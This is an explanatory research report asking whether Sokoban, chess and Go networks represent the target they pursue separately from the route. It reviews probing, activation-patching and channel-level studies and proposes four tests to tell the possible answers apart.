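# Do game-playing networks represent what they are pursuing separately from how they will get there?

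## The games, the networks and how a plan is read from activations

A game-playing neural network takes in a position and computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, before it puts out a move. In the activations of several such networks, researchers have found moves that the network will make many turns later. People who train these networks have reason to ask what the plans are for. In *Pacing Outside the Box*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) describe their study of a network that solves the puzzle game Sokoban as a first step towards detecting the goals that networks learn in training and correcting those that differ from what the designers wanted.

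In this report, the target is what the network pursues in one episode of play, such as the square where a given box should end up. The criterion is what makes a target worth pursuing, such as "boxes on marked squares" or "checkmate", and it stays the same across episodes. A route is the sequence of moves or pushes that leads to the target. A decoded plan consists of the future moves that a researcher reads from the network's activations before the network makes them. Decoded plans clearly contain routes. It is much less clear whether the networks also represent the target separately from the route, or whether they represent only routes and their consequences and choose among them using a fixed, learned preference.

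### Sokoban, chess and Go

Sokoban is a one-player puzzle on a grid of floor and wall. In the version these studies use, each level has four boxes and four target squares, and the player has to get every box onto a target. The player moves one square up, down, left or right. Stepping into a box pushes it one square in the same direction, but if a wall or another box is in the way, nothing moves. The player can never pull a box, so a box in a corner is stuck there, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target square. Much of the game's difficulty comes from pushes like this, which look harmless but cannot be undone.

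Any box may fill any target square, so four boxes and four target squares can be paired in 24 ways, although walls usually rule some out. Each solution uses one of these pairings, called the assignment.

The networks learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. The usual reward is +1 for pushing a box onto a target square, −1 for pushing it off again, +10 for finishing the level and −0.1 for every step. Finishing a level with four boxes therefore earns 14 points, minus the step penalties. The reward reflects the criterion and slightly favours speed, but it does not favour any particular assignment of boxes to targets.

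A Sokoban network receives the target squares as part of its input, so finding them in its activations is unsurprising, and they may be little more than a copy. Chess and Go boards show where the pieces are but not the checkmate or winning score to come, so a network that represented either outcome would have had to construct it.

### The DRC network and the two Sokoban agents

Most of the Sokoban evidence comes from one network design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). They wanted to know whether planning could emerge in a network without a built-in game simulator or search procedure, so they used standard neural network components. Their best version solved 99% of test levels after a billion training steps. It also solved more levels when they made it wait before its first move,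 which suggested that it used the extra computation.

The first part of the network is an encoder, which turns the picture of the board into a grid of numbers. It consists of convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every square, so that its result at a square depends on that square and its near neighbours. Next come three ConvLSTM layers. A ConvLSTM is a convolutional layer with a memory: it carries a state forward in time, and gates control how much of that state it overwrites. The three layers run three times for every move, and each run is a tick. If *i*ₜ is the encoded board at step *t*, *s* the state of all three layers and *f* one run through them, then

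*s*ₜ = *f*( *f*( *f*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *i*ₜ), *i*ₜ), *i*ₜ).

This gives nine layers of computation before each move. The filters in these layers span only three squares by three, so on their own they would carry information one square per layer. To spread information faster, the network also sends every square a pooled summary of the whole board.

The layout of the state is the most helpful feature for reading a plan. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel has one activation for every square of the board. The activations at a given row and column correspond roughly to the square at that position, so a researcher can start with a layer's 32 activations there to find what the network represents about that square.

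Two output stages, or heads, sit at the end. The policy head gives each available move a score, and the scores become probabilities. The value head produces a single number, an estimate of the reward still to come:

*v*(*h*ₜ) = E[ Σ γ^(*t*′−*t*) *R*ₜ′ ], summed over all steps *t*′ from *t* onwards.

Here *h*ₜ is the history of boards so far, *R* the reward at each step and γ a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The value head is used in training, where each update makes a move more probable if it brought more reward than the value head predicted, and less probable if it brought less. In play, the policy head alone determines the move, and the value estimate does not feed back into the layers. So the network's evaluation, meaning whatever makes it choose one route over another, must lie somewhere in the computation that leads to the policy head.

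Two sets of researchers trained agents of this design, each with three layers and three ticks, on the same 900,000 computer-generated levels from a public collection named Boxoban. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied one agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The other belongs to the research organisation FAR.AI. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained and probed it in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, and Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later examined its individual channels and weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

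| | Agent of Bush and colleagues | FAR.AI agent of Taufeeque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 8×8 grid of symbols, seven possible contents per square | 10×10 colour image, one pixel per square, outer ring always wall |
| Training | 250 million steps | 2 billion steps |
| Moves | four directions, or standing still | four directions |
| Cost per step | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The playable area is 8×8 in both cases. The tenfold difference in the penalty per step may be real or an error in one of the write-ups. If it is real, the FAR.AI agent loses 10 of its 14 points on a 100-step solution and the other agent loses only 1, so the FAR.AI agent had a much stronger incentive to take short routes. The FAR.AI agent's channels are also slightly displaced. A value for one square may appear a square or two away, and Taufeeque and colleagues had to correct for this to align the channels with the board.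 They found the same general structure in four more networks that they trained from different random starting points. They did not extend the analysis to the agent with the symbolic input, and findings about one agent are only suggestive about the other.

### The chess and Go networks

The chess studies use the network of Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine. The network is a transformer, the architecture behind language models, and it processes each of the 64 squares as a language model processes a word. The version studied has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, according to *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025). Like the DRC, it has a policy head, which gives a probability to every legal move, and a value head, which predicts the outcome of the game. In normal play, a separate program uses both heads to run a tree search over sequences of moves.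 The policy head suggests moves to try, and the value head evaluates the resulting positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes how the two heads learn from games the engine plays against itself. The value head learns to predict the final result. The policy head learns to match how often the search visited each move, so it learns about winning indirectly, through the search. This training method comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned both Go and chess, and the Go networks have the same two heads.

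Interpretability studies generally examine what the network computes in one pass over a position, without the outside search, because a line of play found by the search doesn't show what the network itself represents. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* and found future moves in Leela's activations. Their version of the network receives only the current board and keeps no state between moves, so it has to compute any plan afresh each time, whereas a DRC agent can carry a plan over from one move to the next.

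### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from a network's activations. The most important probe for Sokoban predicts whether the agent will push a box off a given square later in the episode and, if so, which way the next such push will go. The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. The researcher can look up the correct answer once the episode is over.

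Bush and colleagues ran their agent for 3,000 episodes, labelled every square at every step this way, and fitted a linear classifier to predict each square's label from the 32 activations at that square in a given layer. For each class *k*, the classifier has a vector *w*ₖ of 32 weights and computes the score *w*ₖ · *g*, where *g* is the vector of activations. It predicts the class with the highest score. With five classes, it has 160 parameters, and it uses the same 160 for every square of the board. A classifier this small, looking at one square at a time, cannot solve Sokoban by itself, so if it predicts pushes well, the network must already have computed most of the information needed to predict them.

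To check this, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw board. They scored both probes with F1, a measure between 0 and 1 that combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Plain accuracy would be misleading, because most squares have no further pushes and a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. On 1,000 new episodes, the second-layer probe reached an F1 between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four directions, while the raw-board probe scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. This comparison rather favors the second-layer probe, since the contents of a single square hardly bear on what will happen there. When both probes were given a three-by-three patch of squares, the raw-board probe improved to about 0.4, still far below the second-layer probe's roughly 0.93. Taufeeque and colleagues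 trained a similar probe on the FAR.AI agent, and it predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

When the Bush probe's predictions are drawn on the board as arrows, they tend to form connected lines from boxes to particular target squares, and together they often solve the level. This observation comes from looking at boards rather than from a count. In the further examples in Bush and colleagues' appendix, the arrows from at least one layer solve the level, but some arrows from other layers are missing or wrong. The probe's labels give the directions of pushes and don't include target squares, so the arrows lead to a target square only because the pushes stop there. A person who follows the arrows can name the square where the box will end up, but this does not establish that the network stores that square as the box's target.

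A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds, because activations can carry information that has no effect on the next move. To test for an effect, researchers make an intervention, deliberately changing the activations or the weights to see what the network does differently. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which three boxes stand next to target squares and the fourth can reach a target by a short route or a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations along the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction at the square where the box stood. The agent then solved the level by the long route in 56%, 73% and 81% of cases when they changed the first, second and third layers respectively. With random vectors of similar size, it did so in 32%, 31% and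 4% of cases. A fair part of the effect in the first layer may therefore come from disturbing the activations at all, while very little of it does in the third.

The size of such effects depends heavily on the set-up. Bush and colleagues used vectors from a companion probe for the agent's own steps to divert the agent onto a longer path, and succeeded in at least 90% of cases at every layer. When Taufeeque and colleagues intervened with their own probe for agent steps, on difficult levels and at one square at a time, the agent's action changed accordingly in only 7% of cases, although the probe predicted those steps fairly well (an F1 of 0.72). Interventions with their probe for box directions succeeded in 49% of cases on average, and in 82% when they counted a success if the box could be diverted in any direction that did not immediately get it stuck. Taufeeque and colleagues later suggested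 that such effects can be weak because the representation of the agent's steps matters only while the agent is not pushing a box. That would also fit the stronger result, since in the levels where Bush and colleagues diverted the agent, it was walking to a distant region that contained all the boxes.

Chess researchers mostly intervene by activation patching. They run the network on a slightly altered position, copy some of the activations into its run on the original position, and measure how much the move probabilities change. For the FAR.AI agent, Taufeeque and colleagues often did not need a probe because they could interpret individual channels directly. Path channels mark the squares from which a box or the agent will move in a given direction, and entity channels mainly mark target squares.

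## Three answers, and the tests that tell them apart

Suppose a probe correctly decodes every push a Sokoban agent is about to make to get a box to a target square on the far left of the board. The network could have produced this plan in three ways, and the decoded plan would look the same in each. It may have selected that square first and then worked out how to get the box there. It may have compared several sequences of pushes and selected this one, without ever representing the square as the place to reach. Or it may mark all four target squares and build routes outward from them, so that one route happens to connect this box to this square, although nothing else in the network links the two.

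These possibilities differ in what the network computes on the way from the board to the move:

| Answer | What the network computes, in order |
|---|---|
| Separate target | board → chosen target → route → move |
| Routes plus a fixed evaluation | board → competing routes → move |
| Anchored target | board → marks on all target squares → competing routes → move |

All three answers are compatible with a criterion stored in the weights. Even a network that picks a target before computing a route needs a criterion for picking it, and that criterion can be the same in every episode. The right answer may also differ between networks, since a Sokoban agent is given its target squares on the board, while a chess network has to compute any checkmate position itself.

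### A separate target

A target often remains good even when the route to it has to change. For example, one box may block another's corridor, or a push may require the agent to stand on a square it cannot reach. If the network has stored the target separately, it can look for a new route without having to choose a target again, as it might if it had stored only the route. Two bits are enough to specify which of four target squares a box should go to, while a route of ten pushes in four possible directions can take up to 20 bits. A network that kept a list of each box's target could also detect that two boxes were heading for the same square without tracing both routes to their ends.

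Bush and colleagues and Taufeeque and colleagues both found signs that routes in their Sokoban agents grow from both ends, forward from the boxes and backward from the target squares. To search backward, a network must represent where a route could end before it has the route. But it doesn't have to represent which target a given box will reach, because the board shows all four target squares and the network can search backward from all of them at once.

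Goal-conditioned value functions give a precise version of a separate target. An ordinary value function *V*(*s*) estimates the future reward from a state *s*, for one overall goal that stays the same throughout training. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, trained networks to compute *V*(*s*, *g*), where the goal *g* is a second input. The goal can be a state to reach, a set of states, or a vector that describes an arbitrary reward. In one of their designs, one part of the network turns the state into a vector *a*(*s*), another part turns the goal into a vector *b*(*g*), and a simple function such as the dot product combines them:

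*V*(*s*, *g*) = *a*(*s*) · *b*(*g*)

The goal is fully separable here because a researcher can read *b*(*g*), hold it constant while the state changes, or replace it with another goal's vector and get values for that goal.

Schaul and colleagues trained such a network only on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze, and the values it produced could also guide an agent to goals in the fourth. The network had already encountered states in the fourth room and used the same features for states and goals, so what it had learned about getting around carried over to the new goals. An agent that faces hundreds of thousands of Sokoban layouts might benefit in a similar way from representing its goals separately from how it will reach them.

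However, Schaul and colleagues supplied *g* and built a separate part of the network to process it. A Sokoban agent receives only the board, with the target squares on it, and its value head computes *V*(*s*). To represent its target separately, the agent would have to compute some *g* = *f*(*s*) and then find a route from *s* and *g* together. The experiments with *V*(*s*, *g*) show that such a variable can be useful, but not that training produces one when nobody provides it. Even a separate input does not guarantee a separate representation. Schaul and colleagues also tried a simpler design that joins the state and the goal into one input, whose layers can mix the two from the start.

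### Routes plus a fixed evaluation

The case against a separate target starts with the fact that the same outcomes always earn the same reward, even though the levels differ between episodes. Training can therefore build the preference for these outcomes into the weights, where it applies to every level and no activation has to represent it.

A chosen target square also affects the agent's moves only through the route. Once the network has the right push direction for every square, a separate record of where the box will end up doesn't change the agent's moves or earn it more reward. A DRC agent can carry its route over from one move to the next, so it doesn't need that record to find the route again.

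Search in general does not require a stored destination either. Taufeeque and colleagues list four components of a search algorithm: a representation of states, a model of which states each action leads to, a heuristic for what to explore next, and a value function for choosing a plan at the end. With these four, the destination can simply be where the chosen plan ends. They also claim that their agent has a learned value function, which would be the fourth component.

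A method called successor features makes it possible to say exactly what it means for an aim to disappear into the weights. It goes back to Dayan's *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (1993), which introduced the idea of representing each state by the states that tend to follow it. Let *M*(*s*, *s*′) be the expected number of future visits to state *s*′ for an agent that starts in *s*, with later visits counting for less, and let *R*(*s*′) be the reward in *s*′. Then

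*V*(*s*) = Σ *M*(*s*, *s*′) *R*(*s*′), summed over all states *s*′.

*M* contains what will happen, and *R* contains what it is worth. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the visits to individual states with counts of any features that matter for the reward. If the reward at each step is a weighted sum of features, with weights *w*, then the expected future reward from taking action *a* in state *s* is

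*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *ψ*(*s*, *a*) · *w*,

where *ψ* is the expected discounted total of each feature from that point on. So *ψ* is what will happen and *w* is what is wanted.

Sokoban fits this form. The four features are boxes pushed onto target squares, boxes pushed off them, levels finished, and steps taken. With the FAR.AI agent's rewards, *w* = (1, −1, 10, −0.1). If we ignore the discount, a 30-step solution in which no box ever leaves a target square has *ψ* = (4, 0, 1, 30), and its value is 4 + 10 − 3 = 11. A 50-step solution of the same kind has a value of 9. If the designers dropped the penalty for each step, only the last entry of *w* would change, and both solutions would have a value of 14.

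Keeping *w* separate is useful when *w* changes. Barreto and colleagues give the example of an animal whose desire for water and food changes with its thirst and hunger. An agent that has stored *ψ* for several policies can multiply each by the new *w* and take the action with the highest result, without training on the new task. If its estimates are exact, it will do at least as well as the best of those policies. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) notes that the method assumes a family of tasks with the same dynamics and different rewards. The Sokoban agents, however, trained on only one reward.

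When *w* never varies, the network can fold it into the weights that compute the value. Barreto and colleagues note that one of the features may be the reward itself. In that case *w* only has to pick out that feature, and it contains no information about what earns the reward. Schaul and colleagues make a parallel remark about their own design: with a single goal, *b*(*g*) becomes a constant multiplier. Nor would *w* be easy to identify from the weights, because there are many equally good ways to divide the work between *ψ* and *w*. For any invertible matrix *A*,

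*ψ* · *w* = (*Aψ*) · (*A*⁻ᵀ*w*),

so a network can mix the features in any such way, compensate in the weights, and make exactly the same decisions.

*ψ* still reflects the agent's aims. It describes the future that follows if the agent keeps to a particular policy, and in a trained agent, the reward shaped that policy. The decoded future therefore reflects what training rewarded, even if no activation encodes *w*. This is why someone looking at a decoded Sokoban plan can usually guess the goal of the game.

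The argument from a constant reward is also stronger for the criterion than for the target. Target squares are in different places in different levels, so the network's weights cannot store their locations, only a rule, such as one that favours routes ending on marked squares. The claim that the network keeps no separate record of the *chosen* square assumes that it wouldn't keep a redundant record, but networks do keep redundant records when these have some use. For example, the FAR.AI agent has several path channels for each direction of push. Taufeeque and colleagues think this helps the agent extend its plans faster and keep near and distant moves apart.

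### An anchored target

The planning mechanism that Taufeeque and colleagues describe suggests a position between the other two. Filters that read the board activate path channels next to boxes and target squares, which creates the first pieces of a route. Other filters extend these pieces square by square. When a piece reaches a target square or an obstacle, negative signals, some of them from the entity channels, stop it from going further. Where two directions compete at the same square, each inhibits the other until the stronger one wins. Taufeeque and colleagues classed 59 of the 96 channels in the network's three layers as path channels and only 8 as entity channels.

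On this account, the network represents the target squares separately from the pushes, and this representation affects which routes appear. But the network represents all the target squares in the same way. No variable records which box is going to which square, and only an unbroken chain of pushes connects a box to its square.

This arrangement would suit a network like the DRC. The board shows the locations of the target squares at every step, so the network needs almost no computation to find its anchors. Its filters are small and local, so it can extend a chain of arrows more easily than it can store at each box a pointer to a distant square. It could also resolve a clash between two boxes where their routes meet, without a list of which box is going where. How well that works needs to be tested, since two routes can enter the same target square from different sides and hardly touch before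 then.

An anchored target is easy to mistake for a separate one. A researcher who finds target squares in the activations, changes them, and sees the route change has found something distinct from the route that affects behaviour. This result doesn't establish whether the network also represents a choice among the target squares. In chess, an anchor for a coming checkmate would already be something the network had constructed.

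### Why a probe alone cannot decide

Even if a trained probe can predict which target square each box will reach, the network may not represent that target separately, because a box's complete route is enough to identify its target.

Information theory puts this exactly. The entropy *H*(*X*) is the average number of bits needed to identify *X*, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the number still needed by someone who already knows *Y*. For a complete route,

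*H*(target | route) = 0.

If all 24 ways of assigning four boxes to four target squares in a Sokoban level were equally likely, identifying the right one would take log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits: 2 for the first box, about 1.6 for the second, 1 for the third and none for the last, which has to take the remaining square. The figure is lower in real levels because some assignments are impossible or unlikely. In either case, the boxes' complete routes determine the assignment, since each route ends at a box's target. A probe powerful enough to follow the routes can therefore predict the assignment perfectly, even in a network that stores only routes.

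A route fixes its target, but several routes usually lead to the same square, so *H*(route | target) is greater than zero. A network could therefore represent a target before it represents a route there, and an experiment can look for cases in which the target is settled and the route is not.

A small probe gives somewhat better evidence than a large one. If a linear probe receives only the 32 activations at a box's current square and can predict the distant square where the box will end up, then information about the far end of the route must have reached the box's current square. But the direction of the first push and the layout of the board already make some target squares more likely than others. If the agent always takes its most probable move, the starting board determines the whole episode, including the assignment. The information is always present in some form, so the test is how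 easily a small probe can extract it. The probe should therefore be compared with probes of the same size that receive either the raw board or the parts of the route that the network has computed so far.

The criterion is harder to probe for, because a probe learns from contrasts, such as squares where the next push goes left and squares where it goes right. If the criterion is the same in every episode, every example has the same label, and a classifier could always be right while ignoring the activations. In the notation above, *H*(criterion) = 0, so the activations cannot carry any information about the criterion.

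A researcher can still probe for whether a position *meets* the criterion, because that varies between positions. But whether a position is checkmate, for example, is a fact about what happens, so it belongs with *ψ*. A probe for checkmate would work equally well on a network that detects checkmate to bring it about and on one that detects it to avoid it. In the Sokoban example, a probe might recover the expected number of boxes on target squares without any error, yet not show whether the network gives that number a weight of +1 or −1.

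Two different criteria may also agree in every training level. If every training level has four boxes and four target squares, "every box is on a target square" and "every target square has a box on it" are true in exactly the same positions. The two criteria can differ only in levels with unequal numbers of boxes and target squares, so no probe trained on the training levels can distinguish them.

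One remedy is to vary the criterion, for example by training an agent on several rewards and telling it which one applies, and then to probe for the criterion. But this training also makes it useful for the network to represent the criterion, which it did not need to do before, so finding the criterion in the new network would not show that the original one had represented it. For a network whose criterion has never varied, the evidence has to come from the weights, from interventions, or from behaviour in situations where the candidate criteria favour different actions.

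### Four tests

There are better tests for the target because it varies. The three answers have different implications for when the target appears, whether its code depends on the route, what happens when a researcher changes it, and what happens when a route fails. All of these tests require levels in which at least two boxes are still free and can each go to either of two target squares. Otherwise the walls determine the target, and the network has no choice to represent.

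| Test | Separate target | Routes plus a fixed evaluation | Anchored target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing: can a probe decode a box's target before its route is complete? | Yes | No, the target becomes clear only as the route does | All target squares are decodable from the start, but a box's own target only once its route connects |
| Invariance: does a target keep the same code under different routes? | Yes, and the code changes when the box's target changes | No, since the only code for the target is part of the route | The marks stay the same, but they do so whichever target the box goes to |
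| Writing in: does changing the target code produce a new route? | Yes, for the box concerned | No such code exists; only changes to the routes or the evaluation have an effect | Adding or removing a mark changes the routes, but no mark belongs to a particular box |
| Repair: where does the new route lead after the old one is blocked? | Usually to the same target | To whichever target the best remaining route reaches | To whichever target connects first or most strongly |

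The timing test uses a probe to predict the target at each tick, while the network is still working out the route. Bush and colleagues have already done something similar for the pushes. They made their agent stand still for the first five steps of an episode, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and found that their probes predicted its later behaviour better as the ticks went by. Running a probe for the target over the same ticks would show whether the target settles earlier than the pushes do. The test is informative only when the partial route still leaves two target squares open, because early success elsewhere may only mean that the route has entered a corridor with one exit. Early success may also reflect a crude regularity, such as boxes tending to go to the nearest target square, which the probe can pick up even if the network doesn't use it. A positive result would therefore be evidence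 for a separate target, but not proof.

To test invariance, a researcher trains a probe on episodes in which boxes reach a target by one kind of route, then tests it on episodes in which they reach the same target by another. The routes must differ in their final push as well as at the start. If both end with a push to the left, they share an activation in a path channel right beside the target square, and the probe could rely on that. A second comparison keeps the board the same and changes which target the box goes to, perhaps through an intervention known to redirect the agent. A separate code for the box's target should then change, while a code that only marks the target squares would not, because the squares are all still there.

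Writing in is the most informative of the four tests because it tests what the network uses. The researcher changes the activations that supposedly encode the target, leaves those for the route alone, and checks whether the network produces a suitable new route by itself. If it does, the same method could redirect an agent's search towards an aim the researcher chooses. Bush and colleagues steered their agent onto a longer route by writing in a part of that route, not a new destination.

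A new route would not by itself rule out an anchored target, because an agent with anchored targets should also change its routes if a researcher erases the mark on one target square and creates another elsewhere. The decisive test leaves all the marks in place and tries to send one particular box to a different marked square. Only a network with a separate target has a variable for this. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the researcher may have changed the wrong activations or changed them by too little. Interventions on planned agent steps have already succeeded far more often in one of the two Sokoban agents than in the other.

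In the repair test, the researcher blocks a route partway through an episode and checks where the new route ends. Bush and colleagues tried levels in which an extra wall appears after the start and closes an obvious route between a box and a target. They wanted to know whether the agent would notice the wall and replan, and they give examples in which it forms a new plan. To test for a separate target, the level must also offer a second target square that is now slightly easier to reach, so that the agent has a reason to switch. Even then, an agent may return to the old target because the undamaged end of the old route is still in its memory and favors that target, so the researcher would have to erase this remnant first. If the agent switches to the easier square, it may still have had a separate target and sensibly chosen another one when the wall appeared.

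The test needs another change for chess, because the Leela network keeps nothing from one move to the next. Any repair has to happen within a single pass through its layers. A researcher could disrupt the activations for a move in the middle of a planned line and check whether the later layers produce a different line that reaches the same end.

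## Are Sokoban target squares stored apart from the planned pushes?

The FAR.AI agent stores target squares separately from planned pushes, though in a limited sense. Some of its channels mark the target squares, others hold the planned pushes, and the marks help determine where a route ends. But the marks are close to a copy of the board in the network's input, and nobody appears to have changed the marks alone to see whether the routes change too.

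### The channels that mark targets

In *Interpreting learned search*, an earlier version of their paper on path channels, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels and labelled most of them by what they respond to. A name such as L0H6 means channel 6 of the hidden state in layer 0, both counted from zero.

The eight entity channels respond to different things. L0H6 is the clearest, with positive values on target squares and negative values on boxes and the agent. L1H22 is negative on targets. L2H7 is active on boxes and targets that are still unsolved, so it reflects what remains to be done as well as where things are. L1H31 responds to the squares above and below a target. L1H10 combines targets, boxes and the squares the agent will visit. L0H26 and L1H6 mostly follow the agent and have only a partial target signal. L2H2 is active when the agent stands below a box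 that is already on a target.

Some channels in the path group also respond to targets. L2H17's activation is about +0.75 on target squares and −0.3 on squares that boxes will later cross. L1H15 marks pushes to the right that end on a target, and its activation rises towards the target. Target and path information therefore overlap in some channels, and the group labels describe what each channel mainly does.

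To check the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts each channel's activations from 17 features. Five describe the current board: the agent, floor, boxes on targets, boxes off targets, and empty targets. The other twelve describe the future, such as whether a box will leave the square in a given direction. They then repeated the regression with the five board features alone. The correlations between predicted and actual activations were:

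| Channel group | All 17 features | Board features only |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | 76.7% | 70.7% |
| Box movement | 66.4% | 20.8% |
| Agent movement | 50.8% | 13.3% |
| Combined path | 48.0% | 23.4% |
| No label | 40.3% | 15.5% |

In the text beside these figures, Taufeeque and colleagues write that the board features alone give correlations below 20% for all channels. Their own averages contradict this, slightly for some path channels and clearly for the entity channels. L0H6, which responds to things visible on the board, reaches 96.6% in the full regression, and it could hardly do so if the board features alone gave a correlation below 20%. The sentence is probably a slip. They use it to argue that the network computes plans, and only the path channels matter for that argument.

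The corrected reading is the best evidence that the network stores targets separately from pushes. Future moves add only six percentage points to the correlation for entity channels, but they raise the correlation for box-movement channels from 21% to 66%. The reading also shows that the network had to compute little to get its target marks, since nearly everything a linear model can explain about them is already in the input image.

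### Where routes start and stop

Of the 59 path channels, 20 are for box movements, 10 are for agent movements and 29 combine several directions. Some of the movement channels are short-term, covering roughly the next ten steps, and others are long-term, covering steps 10 to 50. This lets the network store two planned pushes for the same square. If one box will cross a square soon and another will cross it later in a different direction, a long-term channel holds the later push until the first box has passed, and the later push then appears in a short-term channel.

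The encoder starts the routes. It has no nonlinearities, so Taufeeque and colleagues could multiply its filters with the first filters of a ConvLSTM layer to get a single nine-by-nine filter from the picture to a path channel. In a channel for pushes to the right, this filter typically activates squares to the right of a box and to the left of a target, the squares a box would cross if it moved right. But the filter for L0H17, another channel for pushes to the right, starts route segments only at boxes and the agent, not at targets.

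Plan-extension kernels, which are filters between path channels, then lengthen these segments. Linear kernels copy an activation to the next square in the same direction. Separate linear kernels extend routes forward from a box and backward from a target. Turn kernels pass the activation to a channel for another direction. The linear kernels have larger weights, so a route tends to run straight until it can go no further, then turn. None of these kernels is specific to a particular target.

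The kernels extend any route they are given, so the network must also stop the extension where the route ends. Suppose a box is in column 2 and a target in column 6 of the same row, with clear floor between them. The correct plan is active in columns 2 to 5 of the channel for pushes to the right. It must be inactive in column 6, because an activation there would mean pushing the box off the target. On their own, the forward kernel would extend the plan into column 6, and the backward kernel would extend it into column 1, behind the box. Taufeeque and colleagues found this kind of spillover when they applied the kernels to a finished route. They also found negative contributions that cancel it at the target, some from the encoder and some from the target channels in layer 0.

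The target squares affect how routes start and stop, but the stored marks play a smaller part in this than the word "anchor" might suggest. The filters that start a route at a target read the picture directly and do not need the entity channels. The entity channels contribute most clearly to stopping routes, though the encoder supplies part of that signal too.

Target squares may also influence the direction in which routes grow. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that routes tend to extend towards boxes and targets instead of spreading in every possible direction, when the box and target are at most 10 to 15 squares apart. They do not have an explanation. L0H15, a combined path channel that they describe as having a positive field around targets, might be the cause, but this is a guess.

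The route then determines the move. The box-movement channels feed the agent-movement channels with a shift of one square, because the agent has to stand behind a box to push it. The agent-movement channels feed a small set of channels for the next action, which feed the policy head. In Taufeeque and colleagues' description of the circuit, a target mark influences the agent's moves by changing routes. But they leave 21 channels unlabelled, and some of these matter on difficult levels.

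### One box and one target, tick by tick

Taufeeque and colleagues trace the process in a level with two equally good routes from a box to a target, one down and then right, the other right and then down. By the second tick, both routes are partly visible because the encoder has put segments beside the box and beside the target. The activations for "down" and "right" on the box's own square are about equal. From the second tick to the eighth, the linear kernels extend the segments from both ends and the turn kernels take them round the corners. At the sixth tick, competition between the two directions settles the first push as "down", whose connections to itself are slightly stronger.

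Segments therefore exist at the target end before the network has determined the direction of the box's first move. This does not show that the network chooses a target before a route, because there was only one box and one target. The encoder would have started a segment at that target regardless of what the network did next.

Bush and colleagues show similar growth in their agent. In one level, a route extends backward from the lower-right target between the first and fifth ticks, until it meets a box. In other levels, routes extend backward from two targets during the same tick. We would expect this parallel growth if every visible target starts its own segment.

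The connection between a box and a target also depends on an unbroken chain of activations. Taufeeque and colleagues ran the FAR.AI agent on boards much larger than those it trained on, and the activations faded as routes grew longer. The agent failed on zigzag levels larger than 15×15 even though the target was visible throughout, so marking both ends of a route was not enough to connect them. When the researchers multiplied the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2, the routes extended further and the agent solved zigzag levels up to 25×25. This doesn't rule out a stored target, since an agent could represent where a box should go and still fail to find a route, but the change worked by strengthening the process that builds routes.

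### Clearing the stored state

One experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues seems to show that the target channels hardly matter. At each step, they replaced the values that a group of channels had built up over the episode with those the network computes when it starts from an empty memory and sees only the previous picture. The replaced channels therefore carried only one step's worth of computation.

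When they did this to the 59 path channels, the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels fell by 57.6%. Doing it to the other 37 channels, which include the entity channels, lowered the solve rate by 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, they also tried a random 37 of the path channels, and the solve rate fell by 41.3%. So the path channels hold information that the network needs to carry from step to step.

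But target squares never move, so the previous picture shows them in the same places as the current one, and a channel such as L0H6 should recover almost the same values within a single step. The procedure clears the target channels' memory and then immediately restores it. A long route takes many ticks to build, so it cannot be restored as quickly. The difference between the groups therefore reflects how long each kind of information takes to compute, and a network that relied heavily on its target marks could produce the same numbers.

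Taufeeque and colleagues cleared all 37 channels together, so the 10.5% can't be attributed to the entity channels in particular either. Only 8 of the 37 are entity channels. Another 8 are for the next action, and the remaining 21 have no labels.

A better test would remove the target marks at every tick, for example by setting each entity channel to its average value across many boards. Taufeeque and colleagues ablated one such channel, L1H10. Their informal notes call it a very important feature and record that ablating it changed 18 of 20 levels. But L1H10 also carries information about boxes and the agent's future squares, and the change may have come from losing that. Their systematic interventions covered path and next-action channels but not entity channels. Rewriting the box-movement channels produced the intended alternative action in 86% of cases, and rewriting the next-action channels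 did so in about 99%.

### Levels with no agent, and levels with extra boxes

Bush and colleagues took a different approach and gave their agent boards unlike any in its training. They reasoned that if the agent plans by looking for routes that connect boxes to targets, it should do so on any board that contains both.

The first set of levels has walls, boxes and targets but no agent, so nothing the network does can affect the level. The probe still decodes routes that grow over the first six steps and join boxes to targets. The second set has five or six boxes and as many targets, while training levels always had four of each, and the routes again join the boxes to the targets. Guez and colleagues had already found that agents of this design can solve levels with extra boxes, and the decoded routes suggest how they do it.

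From these examples, Bush and colleagues infer that the agent has a learned search procedure whose "goal" is to find a feasible route for pushing a box to a target. This goal is a condition that a route must meet rather than a target square, and the examples do not show that any activation represents it. A network would also join boxes to targets on these boards if its filters started segments beside every box and every target and extended them until they met. It would do this as readily with six boxes as with four, and it could start without an agent on the board. The filters that Taufeeque and colleagues describe work this way, although they found them in the other agent.

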